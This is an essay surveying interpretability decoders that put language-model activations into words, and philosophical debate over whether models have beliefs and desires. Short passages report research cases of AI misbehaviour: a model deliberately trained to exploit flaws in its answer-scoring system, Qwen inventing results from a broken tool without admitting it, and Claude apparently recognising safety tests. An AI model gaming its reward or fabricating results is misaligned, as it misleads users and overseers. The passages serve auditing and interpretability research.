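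The method also did better than a sparse autoencoder in an audit of a Claude model that researchers had secretly trained to exploit flaws in the system scoring its answers. One of its habits was adding chocolate to recipes. The autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none that showed why the model added it. The verbaliser described such habits as known biases of the scoring system, which helped an AI auditor find the cause without seeing the training data.

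### How much of the description is true?

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, described activations as encoding Claude's thoughts, but the method's descriptions of activations contain many errors. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four decoders that Anthropic had released for other companies' models. A reader who saw only the descriptions answered 79 to 86 per cent of multiple-choice questions about the original text correctly, including questions about its topic and tense. Yet the original text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93 per cent of the claims in the descriptions. For example, one text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the decoder gave three other names in a single passage.

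A claim counted as unsupported if the text neither stated nor implied it, so a correct report of something the model believed but the text left out would have counted against the decoder. But that can't explain the invented names, and a reader would have to check a log with errors like these line by line.

Lek and colleagues also tested whether descriptions capture details that similar texts don't share. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" use the same words but differ on who lent the book. For pairs like this, they compared the probability a reader assigned to the correct answer after seeing the right description with the probability after seeing the other text's description. In decoders they trained themselves, the right description initially made the correct answer about two to three times as probable as the other text's description did. After a few hundred rounds of training,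 this rose to about three to eleven times. The descriptions captured this kind of detail better even as their false and unsupported claims increased.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims by rewarding true ones in a short final stage of training. They also found evidence that decoders do more than repeat the input. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age group or the period in which a book was written. For almost every wording of the question, it did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text.

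Another of their tests concerns mode. They gave Qwen clerical tasks that were impossible because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records". If these descriptions are right, Qwen was not treating its own statement as true, and a log of its beliefs should record that. However, the results varied widely between training runs.

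Descriptions have been much less useful for working out why a model did something. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes such as one Gemma made about a short piece of code. Gemma misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They asked another model to predict whether changes like this would affect behaviour. Its predictions were no better with an oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder than with the transcript alone. Reason logging would need information about which detail caused the behaviour, but the natural language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly included this for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that had an effect.

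Decoders are also unreliable at recovering reasoning that a model doesn't write down. *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* tests them on mathematics problems that a model answers immediately, and concludes "possibly, but definitely not reliably".

### A sentence for any state

A decoder describes a model's internal states in sentences because the decoder is a language model, whatever form those states have. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) presents an oracle that answers questions in English about an image-generating model's activations. Those activations may represent a scene more as a picture does than as a sentence does, but we couldn't tell this from the form of the oracle's answers.

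Accurate reconstruction doesn't show that a description is correct either. Suppose a decoder receives the number 3 from the heater that stores only the difference between its target and the room's temperature, and produces the sentence "The heater believes that the room is at 18 degrees and wants it to be at 21." A reconstructor can subtract 18 from 21 and recover the 3 exactly. It can do the same with "The heater believes that the room is at 15 degrees and wants it to be at 18." Both descriptions allow perfect reconstruction, though nothing in this heater corresponds to the belief or to the desire.

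Šekrst and Geld make a similar objection. They imagine a description that says an activation occurs with words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to identify the vector, in which case the second could be false or missing without lowering the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did find that deleting true claims about the input text harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, so the score is some evidence of truth. But the effect was noisy, and they didn't test claims about what the model was thinking.

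This gap matters most for mode. Descriptions of Claude's activations suggested more often during safety tests than in ordinary use that Claude thought it was being tested. They tended to suggest this less when the researchers made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state responds to the difference between tests and ordinary use. But they argue that a state that responded only to how artificial a prompt looked would produce the same results, even if Claude had not concluded that it was being tested. They make the same point about the reward experiment, where the altered state might have been a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards certain answers.

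One proposal is that decoders should report separately which state a description refers to and what that state supposedly does. Researchers should treat the claim about what the state does as a hypothesis until they have tested it by intervening on the model, especially if a mistake would have serious consequences.

The attitude words in a log would need this kind of test. Researchers could change "believes that the door is locked" to "wants the door to be locked", rebuild both vectors, and add the difference to the model's activations. If the two vectors were almost identical, the reconstruction score would not support the word "believes". If they differed, adding the difference should make the model stop reporting that the door is locked and start trying to lock it. None of these studies has shown that a decoder can pass such a test.

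### Which beliefs belong in the log

A log could never be complete if believing something means also believing everything that trivially follows from it. Someone who believes that the door is locked arguably also believes that the door is locked or the Moon is made of cheese, and the same goes for any other claim after "or". Chalmers suggests listing only occurrent attitudes, or only the most significant ones, or letting people search the log for attitudes that meet some criterion.

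Decoders read activations, so they are suited to listing occurrent attitudes, the ones active at a given moment. But such a list could miss a stored goal that becomes active only in rare circumstances, which may be what a safety researcher wants to find. Searching for particular attitudes would cover stored ones too, but researchers would have to know what to search for, and thought logging was supposed to remove that requirement. It seems best to keep a running list of active attitudes and also search for the stored ones that would matter most.

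Another difficulty is that the content of a belief can depend on things outside the system. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet like Earth where the clear liquid in the oceans is a different substance, XYZ, instead of H₂O. A person there could have the same internal states as someone on Earth, but their beliefs about "water" would be about XYZ. Many philosophers conclude that internal states alone don't determine what a belief is about.

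Suppose two copies of an AI model each control a different house and are in exactly the same internal state, which represents that the front door is locked. Each copy's state is about its own house's front door, so one could be true and the other false. A log based only on activations would contain the same entry for both copies.

Chalmers replies that the log can take facts about the environment as input, such as which door each copy's sensor is attached to. If those facts are unknown, the log can use a description that fits both cases, such as "the door that my sensor monitors is locked". He also thinks that mental states have narrow content, which depends only on what is inside the system and is often enough to explain what the system does. The shared description would explain why each copy leaves its door alone, but we would need to know which door each sensor is attached to to find out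 which copy was wrong.

### When several logs fit equally well

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a paper for the ESPP 2026 conference, questions whether there is a single correct log of a system's attitudes. If interpretationism is true, and several incompatible sets of attitudes make equally good sense of the system's behaviour and internal organisation, the contents of the log depend on choices the interpreter made beforehand. The paper concludes that we must either reject interpretationism or justify constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

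Existing decoders show how such choices can affect the result. Before training the verbaliser to reconstruct vectors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude read passages of text and summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They then trained the verbaliser on those summaries, and acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses an experiment that gave decoders different starting points. The plausibility of the descriptions fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent when they started out plausible, and rose only from 0.08 to 0.7 per cent when they started out implausible. Lek and colleagues cite a study in which decoders with different starting points reconstructed vectors with similar accuracy but produced descriptions that differed in plausibility. The descriptions therefore depended partly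 on choices made by whoever set up the training.

Chalmers can take the first way out, because thought logging doesn't depend on interpretationism. It could rely on the information principle and the use principle, which concern a state's causes and effects. These principles might still leave some choices open, but internal facts can rule out many rival interpretations that fit a system's behaviour. For example, an engineer can look up the two numbers that a heater stores for its temperature reading and its target.

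Some of the remaining differences between logs would be harmless, like recording the same temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. When the differences are real, a log could include only what all the acceptable interpretations share. For the heater with one number, it would record that the room is three degrees below the target, without listing a separate belief and desire. This would not be enough if one log listed a war as a model's goal and another listed it as something the model expected. Researchers would then have to look for an intervention for which the two logs imply different results. If no such intervention were possible, it would be hard to identify an error in either log.

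## What different theories of belief conclude about the same system

Suppose a company uses a language model to manage its website. A monitoring program alerts the model that the main server has stopped responding. The model sends visitors to a backup server, tries to restart the main one, postpones an update that needs it, and tells a customer that the main server is down. When the main server recovers, the model sends visitors back to it and installs the update.

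Researchers also apply a truth probe to the model's internal states, and it classifies "the server is down" as true while the model deals with the problem. No part of the weights stores this proposition alone, as expected for news that arrived a minute ago. But the lasting facts that the model relies on don't have their own weights either. For example, the weights that help store the fact that nobody can update a server that is down also help store many other facts.

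Philosophers can agree on all of this and still disagree about whether the model believes the server is down and whether it wants the server to work again.

### Belief as the best explanation of behaviour

Interpretationists hold that the model has this belief if the belief is part of a good explanation of its behaviour. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett are the best-known defenders of this view. Davidson held that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about what a speaker believes. Dennett's method is to treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. The model has received the alert and its job is to keep the website available, so we predict that it will send visitors elsewhere. For Dennett, any system whose behaviour this method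 predicts well is a believer in the fullest sense.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, say that a good explanation yields accurate predictions that cover a wide range of circumstances and are easy to derive. If we say that an apple falls because it wants to, we can predict very little, because we have no independent way to tell when it wants to. But if a friend wants coffee, we can predict that she will want less of it after three cups. Attributing to the model the belief that the server is down likewise helps us predict what it will do if a customer wants to download a file or an engineer proposes a test. Someone could in principle predict the same things from the weights, but the calculation would be far too long to carry out. An interpretationist therefore concludes that the model has both the belief and the desire.

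An interpretationist can attribute beliefs to a model that makes some mistakes. People also shiver and misspeak, and their beliefs and desires don't explain this. If the model once reported record traffic on the server while the server was down, we could treat the report as a lapse. But if it contradicted itself about everything, Lederman and Mahowald say, an interpretationist would conclude that it had no beliefs.

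Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and desires to language models. If slightly rewording the alert made our model ignore the outage, it would be hard to say that the model was pursuing a goal. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own attitudes, or the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and tell different users different things to achieve it. The second reply is risky because almost any answer could be an attempt to please someone, and by Lederman and Mahowald's standards, an explanation that fits every answer is a poor one.

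In the version of their paper published in 2026, Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss agents that write and test software over many steps. Such an agent breaks a task into parts and changes its plan when something fails, which looks much more like wanting something than choosing between two outcomes in a questionnaire does. But they list reasons for doubt: the user sets the agent's goals, the agent usually starts each session with no memory of the last, and its behaviour may come from a mix of influences with no clear order of priority.

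The first of these reasons is weak. An employee who restarts a server because her manager told her to may still want it to work. People with amnesia have desires, so loss of memory doesn't rule them out either. The patchwork is a more serious problem, because it would mean that no single set of desires predicts what the agent does when its influences conflict.

### Names that nobody has used before

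Lederman and Mahowald also argue, without assuming interpretationism, against the view that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a photocopier, and has no beliefs, desires or intentions. The psychologist Alison Gopnik proposed the comparison, and Lederman and Mahowald call their version of it bibliotechnism.

A photocopied biography of Shakespeare contains meaningful sentences, although the photocopier means nothing by them. The word "Shakespeare" on the copy refers to the poet because it is causally connected to a word an author wrote. Language models also produce sentences that nobody has written before, but Lederman and Mahowald think bibliotechnism can explain why these have meaning. On their account, each word gets its meaning from the training text. The whole sentence makes sense because the model is sensitive to whether its training text made sense, and a model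 that had learned from gibberish would produce gibberish.

New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and state true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but that reference can't come from the training text if nobody there had used the name for him. Our model could do something similar by naming the outage "Incident Heron" and using that name in its messages for the rest of the day.

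Perhaps some person's intentions give the name its reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people:

| Whose intentions? | Their objection |
|---|---|
| People who rated the model's answers during training | A model without this training could probably do the task well enough too |
| The model's creators | Two teams might build the same model, one to chat and one to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the first model's names referred |
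| The user who wrote the prompt | A random process might produce the same prompt by chance |
| The reader | If it were enough that a reader can learn something from the text, a frog whose croak sounded like "rain" before wet nights would be speaking English |

According to a standard theory, people introduce a name by intending it to refer to something. If the model has intentions, it can do the same, so there is no puzzle.

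Lederman and Mahowald present this as some evidence, though not proof, that the model has attitudes. One could deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone. Or the name might abbreviate the description around it, whose words already have meanings that come from human writers. It would then refer to Robespierre without any intention on the model's part. But this proposal is incomplete, because it doesn't explain what makes the name stand for that description.

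### Too many believers?

In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* (2026), DeVita objects that interpretationism finds mental states where there are none. We could explain a robot vacuum cleaner's route by saying that it wants to find dust, but this might be false even if it fits the route well. DeVita adds that people evolved the ability to infer mental states among creatures with brains like their own. The tendency to see a mind in a chatbot is therefore poor evidence that it has one.

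Interpretationists can reply that a system doesn't have beliefs and desires just because it is convenient to describe it that way. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) explain in *AI Wellbeing* that Dennett required beliefs and desires to explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. If a few rules about turning at walls predict the vacuum cleaner's route just as well, it has no desire to find dust. Nobody has a comparably short set of rules that predicts what our model does.

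Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend a version of the view that they call objective interpretationism. Goldstein outlined it in a comment on a blog post by pauldfr about "as if" mental states. On this view, tectonic plates exist if they belong to the best theory of geology, and they belong to it if they help to explain the geological data. In psychology the data are behaviour, so beliefs exist if they belong to the best theory of behaviour. Beliefs that meet this test are real, as tectonic plates are, rather than "as if" states. Our model therefore has beliefs if the best theory of its behaviour includes them, whether or not anyone finds it useful to describe the model that way.

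pauldfr replied that we accept tectonic plates because we infer that they are units with effects of their own, and was unsure whether we could infer this about beliefs without also assuming internal representations. The doubt is reasonable, since geologists can measure a plate's movement directly as well as infer it from earthquakes. For a belief, the nearest equivalent would be to find and change the internal state that produces the behaviour.

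The philosopher Ned Block described the hardest case for interpretationism in 1981. He imagined a machine whose programmers had written a sensible reply to everything a person could type in a conversation of limited length. The machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the matching reply. It seems intelligent from the outside, but Block thought it obviously had no intelligence of its own.

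Such a table would be enormous. If a person could send any of 1,000 messages at each turn, there would be 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, possible ten-turn conversations. But in principle there could be a table for our model's job too, with an entry for every sequence of alerts and messages. It would behave just as the model does, so it seems interpretationists would have to credit it with the same beliefs.

Lederman and Mahowald discuss a simpler case, the early chatbot ELIZA. They say that anyone who thought it had beliefs would be wrong, because describing it as a lookup table predicts its mistakes better. This argument doesn't help with Block's machine, which makes no telltale mistakes and has too many entries for anyone to predict its replies by reading them. An interpretationist could accept that the machine has beliefs, or dismiss the case because nobody could build it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini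 mention a third option, "supplemented" interpretationism, which adds a background condition to the requirement that behaviour make sense. The condition might be that the behaviour doesn't come from a table, but then whether a system has beliefs depends partly on what happens inside it.

Language models aren't tables of this kind. Othello has four possible opening moves, and researchers trained a version of the Othello network only on games that began with three of them. Goldstein and Levinstein report that it played games with the fourth opening equally well, which a table without entries for those games could not have done. They also describe a network that learned a form of addition. It first memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones, but later developed a general method and dropped the memorised answers. So although Block's machine is a problem for interpretationism as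 a theory of belief, it gives us little reason to doubt that our model has beliefs.

### Dispositions and experience

Dispositionalists define belief by what the believer tends to do. The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus held that people believe something if, given their desires and circumstances, they are disposed to act as if it were so. Our model is disposed to act as if the server were down, so by this definition it believes that the server is down. It is also disposed to do what would bring the server back if its beliefs were true, so by the corresponding definition of desire it wants the server to work. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that, on such theories, even a simple program that learns from rewards and produces no language could have beliefs.

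But outward behaviour alone can mislead. If the model knew that the company was holding an emergency drill, it might send visitors to the backup without believing that the server was down. Many dispositionalists therefore also count cognitive dispositions, such as the tendency to draw conclusions. A model that knows it is in a drill shouldn't conclude that customers' orders are at risk.

Eric Schwitzgebel also includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as a feeling of surprise if the server turned out to be working. On his view, a system with only some of the usual dispositions is a borderline believer. If our model isn't conscious, it acts and draws conclusions like a believer but lacks the feelings, so there is no simple answer to whether it believes that the server is down.

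Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that Schwitzgebel gives no argument that adding experience improves the explanation. They think we could learn that visiting aliens had beliefs without knowing whether they were conscious. Schwitzgebel could answer that we would learn only that the aliens were at least borderline cases of belief. The two sides might then agree about everything the aliens do and feel, and disagree only about how much of this is needed for the word "belief" to apply.

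Experience matters more for desire. According to the hedonic theory, wanting the server to work means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be working. On this view, a model that can't feel pleasure has no desires, however hard it tries to restart the server. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that someone could keep a promise purely from duty and take no pleasure in it. If she still wants to keep the promise, pleasure isn't necessary for desire.

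### The state behind the behaviour

Representationalists require an internal state that represents that the server is down and has the causal role of a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions that different theories place on representation, and argue that language models meet all of them. Here is what each would mean for our model:

| Condition | What it means for the state |
|---|---|
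| It carries information | Someone could use it to tell whether the server is down |
| It affects behaviour | Changing it would change what the model does about visitors |
| It takes part in familiar reasoning | With the fact that the update needs the server, it leads the model to postpone the update |
| It mirrors the structure of what it represents | Relations between the model's states for the server, the backup and the website match those between the things themselves |
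| A selective process produced it | Training favoured states that keep track of such things |

The probe mainly provides evidence about the first condition. To check the second and third, researchers would have to change the state and see whether the model sent visitors back to the main server and went ahead with the update. So a representationalist should say that the model may well believe the server is down, but that the evidence is incomplete. Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions on belief would require still more evidence. The evidence for desire is weaker, because nobody has examined the state that represents the server as something to repair.

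Goldstein and Levinstein think the question will be easier to settle for representationalists than for interpretationists. We have less behavioral evidence about language models than about people, but we can examine everything that happens inside a model.

Representationalists disagree about whether a model's weights store a particular belief, such as the belief that nobody can update a server that is down. Those who think each stored belief needs a separate symbol will say the model doesn't have this belief. For those who require only that a belief can change and have effects separately from others, the answer depends on whether an intervention can isolate it, however many weights it shares. The two groups could agree on every experimental result and still disagree about whether the model has the belief.

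In 2018, Grace Helton proposed the further requirement that a state is a belief only if its owner could change it in response to strong evidence against it. A model's weights stay fixed after training, which suggests that it can't meet this requirement. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models learn from what they read in a conversation, as ours does when the server recovers. By Helton's standard, our model could therefore have a belief about the server while the facts stored in its weights were not beliefs.

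### Agents that write down what they believe

Some AI agents store their beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe the inhabitants of Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant is a program that writes its observations in a memory file and uses a language model to score how important each one is and how relevant it is now. The model then draws general conclusions from the observations and plans the day, and the plan also goes into the file.

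One inhabitant's initial description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The inhabitant invited the others, asked what they would like to do there and added their suggestions to its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the best candidate for a belief in such an agent is a sentence in its file, and that the best candidate for a desire is a sentence that begins "You desire that". The program gives these sentences their roles by passing them to the language model when it makes a plan.

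If our model kept such a file, "The server is down" might be one line of it. The file, unlike the weights, would store each line separately, so an engineer could delete that line and leave the others unchanged. Because this is very close to Fodor's picture of sentences in boxes, even a strict representationalist could say that the agent as a whole believes that the server is down.

A line in the agent's file may be only a note, since a language model might ignore it, just as people write "buy milk" on a list and then ignore it. Whether the line is a belief therefore depends on what the agent does with it. Engineers could test this by changing the line to "The server is working" and seeing whether the agent installs the update. They should also check that the agent isn't relying on the original alert, which might still be in the text it is reading.

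### From one answer to a whole mind

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue, without relying on any particular theory of belief, that ChatGPT has a full mental life. They start from what they consider simple observations, such as that when we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers correctly.

They then infer some mental states from others. Anything that reliably answers questions about a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows something believes it. Answering is also an action, actions require intentions, and anything that intends to do something has the goal of doing it. If our model correctly answers a customer who asks why the site is slow, it has knowledge and beliefs about the server and at least the goal of answering. Cappelen and Dever say this reasoning doesn't depend on how the system works inside, so the probe and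 the weights make no difference.

A sceptic will object that the first step assumes the conclusion, because understanding a question already requires a mind. Cappelen and Dever reply that we can tell other people understand questions without first examining their neurons or choosing a theory of mind, and they ask why a machine should have to meet a higher standard. They also reject the argument that ChatGPT is "just" predicting text, since a van Gogh painting is both pigment in oil and a work of art. They argue that odd mistakes don't show that ChatGPT has no mind either, because children make plenty of them.

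These replies defeat some quick objections to machine minds, but they don't justify the first observation. Block's machine would also seem to understand the question about France. If we should trust the observation in that case, the machine has a full mental life too; otherwise, how a system produces its answers matters.

Cappelen and Dever treat the connections as reasonable inferences, not as definitions. If each connection held independently in nine cases out of ten, the two-step inference from answering to belief would be right 81 per cent of the time, and the three-step inference from answering to a goal about 73 per cent. They would reply that the conclusions support one another, since evidence of action strengthens the case for belief. This reply is fair only if we have evidence of action that doesn't come from the same first observation.

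### Attitudes that need no mind

Chalmers proposes a way to avoid part of the dispute. People usually understand beliefs and desires as mental states, which only something with a mind can have. Saying that a machine has models and goals is less controversial. His generalized attitudes include states like these, and a system can have them without having a mind or containing anything that resembles a sentence. So our model could have the generalized counterpart of a belief that the server is down, even if it isn't conscious and has no separate symbol for the server. Chalmers accepts that he still has to say exactly what such an attitude requires.

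Chalmers's later term "quasi-belief" is more precise. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he presents the systems we talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that Chalmers defines a quasi-belief the way interpretationists define belief. Interpretationists offer their definition as a theory of what belief is, whereas Chalmers is only saying how he will use a new word.

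By this definition, our model has a quasi-belief that the server is down and a quasi-desire for it to work. Block's table has both too, but this is no longer an objection, because nobody has said that a quasi-belief is a belief. Generalized attitudes could give a different result if we defined them by the causes and effects of particular internal states. The model might then have one about the server that the table lacks, because the table's entries about the outage don't all share a state.

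DeVita complains that explanations in terms of quasi-attitudes are "psychological in name only". These explanations borrow the vocabulary of belief and desire, and may miss what is distinctive about a model's own states. DeVita would replace that vocabulary with three kinds of state that relate a query to a store of information and an output. In a K-state, the counterpart of knowledge, the system picks out one true answer. In a B-state, the counterpart of belief, it attaches a degree of certainty to each answer. In a D-state, the counterpart of desire, it ranks the answers relative to a goal and outputs the highest-ranked one.

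If someone asked our model what was wrong with the website, it might be in a B-state that assigns 0.9 to a server failure and 0.1 to a network fault. The D-state is a poorer substitute for desire than the B-state is for belief, because a search engine that ranks pages for its users would also be in a D-state. DeVita allows the ranking to come from the user or from within the system, so we would still need to know what makes a goal the system's own.

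The charge that Chalmers has changed the subject matters for some purposes but not others. An engineer who wants to know whether the model will install the update needs only the quasi-belief. The charge does matter if we want to know whether stopping the model from repairing the server harms it. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that on one important account, being harmed depends on having desires that can be satisfied or frustrated, and introducing a new word wouldn't settle whether the model has them.

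### Reasons for denying that the model believes it

Eliminativists such as Paul and Patricia Churchland doubt that anything has beliefs, because they regard belief and desire as crude everyday notions that science may replace. The argument about Networks A and B supports a similar conclusion for a different reason, and in our model's case it depends on whether states that share weights can act separately. The Churchlands' broader doubt would apply to the engineer as much as to the model.

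Other sceptics accept that people have beliefs but deny that language models are like people. Shanahan, in *Talking about Large Language Models*, warns that chatbots can seem like thinking creatures even though they are fundamentally unlike us. In 2023 he and two colleagues proposed thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. We can then speak of what its character believes, as we do with a character in a play, without saying that the underlying system believes it.

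One of their examples is the game of twenty questions. A chatbot says it has thought of an object, answers the user's questions about it, and names an object when the user gives up. But if the program generates that last reply again, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. So it evidently hadn't settled on an object when it said it had.

We could run a similar test on our model by regenerating its later actions several times from the same point. If it treated the server as down every time, it would pass where the chatbot failed. An actor playing an engineer also doesn't usually redirect real visitors, as the model does. But someone who accepts the role-play account can say that the model is still playing an engineer, only with equipment that works. Goldstein would answer that the agent in that conversation has the beliefs. The two sides may then disagree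 more about which entity has beliefs than about whether any entity does.

In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) takes the more moderate position that these systems have very few attitudes. One way to develop this view is to attribute to the model a single goal, to make suitable contributions to a conversation, and beliefs about which contributions are suitable. The model could then tell the customer that the server is down without believing anything about the server. This is plausible for a system that only chats, but less so for our model, which tries to restart the server even when nobody is talking to it.

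*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that language models can't plausibly have the kinds of intentions that meaning requires. It also rejects the idea that their words could have meaning without those intentions, either by borrowing it from the people who normally use the words or by getting it from how concepts relate to one another. But it accepts that people can learn true things from what a model writes, so the customer could learn that the server is down even if the model's words meant nothing.

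This argument is nearly the reverse of Lederman and Mahowald's, which starts from the apparent fact that a model's new names refer to things and infers that it probably has intentions. The paper instead starts from the claim that the model has no suitable intentions, and infers that its words have no meaning. Both arguments connect meaning with intention, so we can't use that connection to decide between them. We need evidence about intentions that doesn't depend on whether the words are meaningful, such as evidence that the model makes plans and keeps to them.

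### Arguments that explain a mind away

Many sceptics argue that we can explain a model's behaviour without beliefs. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine two such strategies.

The robustness strategy points to failures. If a student did well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but only guessed on everyone else's, we would doubt that she understood arithmetic. Language models have failed in similar ways. Some gave the standard answer to a riddle about a surgeon who can't operate on her own son, even in an altered version that the answer didn't fit.

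Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a failure is evidence against an ability only if nothing else explains the failure better. Models have miscounted the letters in "strawberry" because they receive the word in pieces rather than letter by letter. People who know that Noah built the ark still answer "two" when someone asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on board. We conclude that they answered too quickly, not that they don't know the story. Likewise, if our model missed an alert in an unfamiliar format, it might have failed to read the alert but still be able to form beliefs about servers.

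The second strategy appeals to how the model came about or how it works. The sceptic says the model was trained to predict text, so we don't need beliefs to explain why it writes "the server is down". This argument succeeds only if the sceptic's explanation competes with the one that mentions beliefs and is better than it. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that it usually competes, since we can explain an engineer's behaviour by her neurons without denying that she has beliefs. They also doubt that it is better, because "it predicts the next token" would be true whatever the model wrote, so we can't use it to work out what the model will write.

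Suppose a sceptic offered a more specific explanation than the belief that the server is down, and said that our model sends visitors to the backup whenever the words "not responding" appear in its input. The model should then also send them there when a message says the office printer is not responding, and should do nothing when an engineer writes that the server has caught fire. We can test both predictions. If the model ignored the printer message but sent visitors to the backup after the engineer's message, the sceptic would need another explanation.

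Some sceptics say that a system with the wrong history can't understand anything, however well it behaves. One such objection is that the training text never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a model might learn to represent what people intend to predict what they write. Goldstein and Levinstein make the same point about facts, arguing that predicting the next word of a physics textbook is easier for a system that represents some physics.

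Grzankowski and colleagues defend a cautious alternative, modest inflationism. They think we can attribute a mental state to a language model if the model meets undemanding conditions that some plausible theory sets for that state. For belief, they use Fodor's requirement of an internal state with the right content and causal role, and call such a state an F-belief. Human belief may involve more, such as self-awareness, but they hold that F-belief is still a genuine kind of mental state and not just a label.

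That last claim separates their view from Chalmers's quasi-beliefs. It needs more support than they give it, because anyone who thinks all mental states require consciousness will deny that F-belief is mental. They do show that the usual debunking arguments don't settle the question, but showing that our model has F-beliefs would take the same experiments as any other representationalist verdict.

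### Which disagreements are about the model?

| View | Does the model believe that the server is down? | Does it want the server to work? | What could change the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism | Yes | Yes | Erratic behaviour, or a better explanation of it |
| Dispositionalism without experience | Yes | Yes | Finding that it was only acting as if the server were down |
| Dispositionalism with experience | Borderline if it isn't conscious | Borderline, or no on the hedonic theory | Evidence about consciousness |
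| Representationalism | Probably | Not yet known | Interventions on the internal states |
| Representationalism with separate symbols | Only if it has one, for example in a file | Only if it has one | Finding such symbols |
| The argument from whole behaviour | Yes | Yes | Showing that it doesn't really answer questions |
| Quasi-attitudes | It quasi-believes it | It quasi-wants it | Erratic behaviour |
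| Role play | Its character does | Its character does | Finding attitudes that don't depend on the role |
| Very few attitudes | Probably not | Probably not | Action that goals about conversation can't explain |
| General eliminativism | No | No | A science of the mind that keeps beliefs and desires |

We can find out what a disagreement is about by changing one fact at a time. Suppose that rewording the alert made the model ignore the outage. Interpretationists would no longer say that the model believes there is an outage, and representationalists would doubt that the state the probe detected functioned as a belief. Stability matters to both views, so experiments that reword the alert are relevant to both.

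Suppose instead that the model behaved just as well, but the probe failed on closer inspection and nobody could find any state that represented the server. Representationalists would start to doubt that the model had beliefs about the server, while most interpretationists would not. They would disagree about what belief requires, even though they agreed on the facts about the model. Block's machine produces the same disagreement, because its design is already fully known.

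Evidence that the model was conscious would matter to Schwitzgebel and to anyone who holds the hedonic theory of desire, but not to Dennett. Finding a separate symbol for every fact would satisfy the strictest representationalists but would not change Cappelen and Dever's conclusion. For almost everyone, whether the model has stable goals is still partly a factual question, so each theory's verdict on desire is less certain than its verdict on belief.

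More experiments won't settle what the word "belief" requires, but we can still argue about it. Grzankowski and colleagues compare it with the word "plant". Biologists persuaded people that kelp isn't a plant, but they still looked for a natural group that included most of what people already called plants. If people readily say that language models believe things, this is some reason to prefer a theory of belief that includes them, but a weak one, since some people said the same of ELIZA. Goldstein and Levinstein raise the possibility that our existing concepts give no definite answer for systems so unlike us. We would then have to choose a concept, and an engineer might reasonably choose a different one from someone worried about harming the model.
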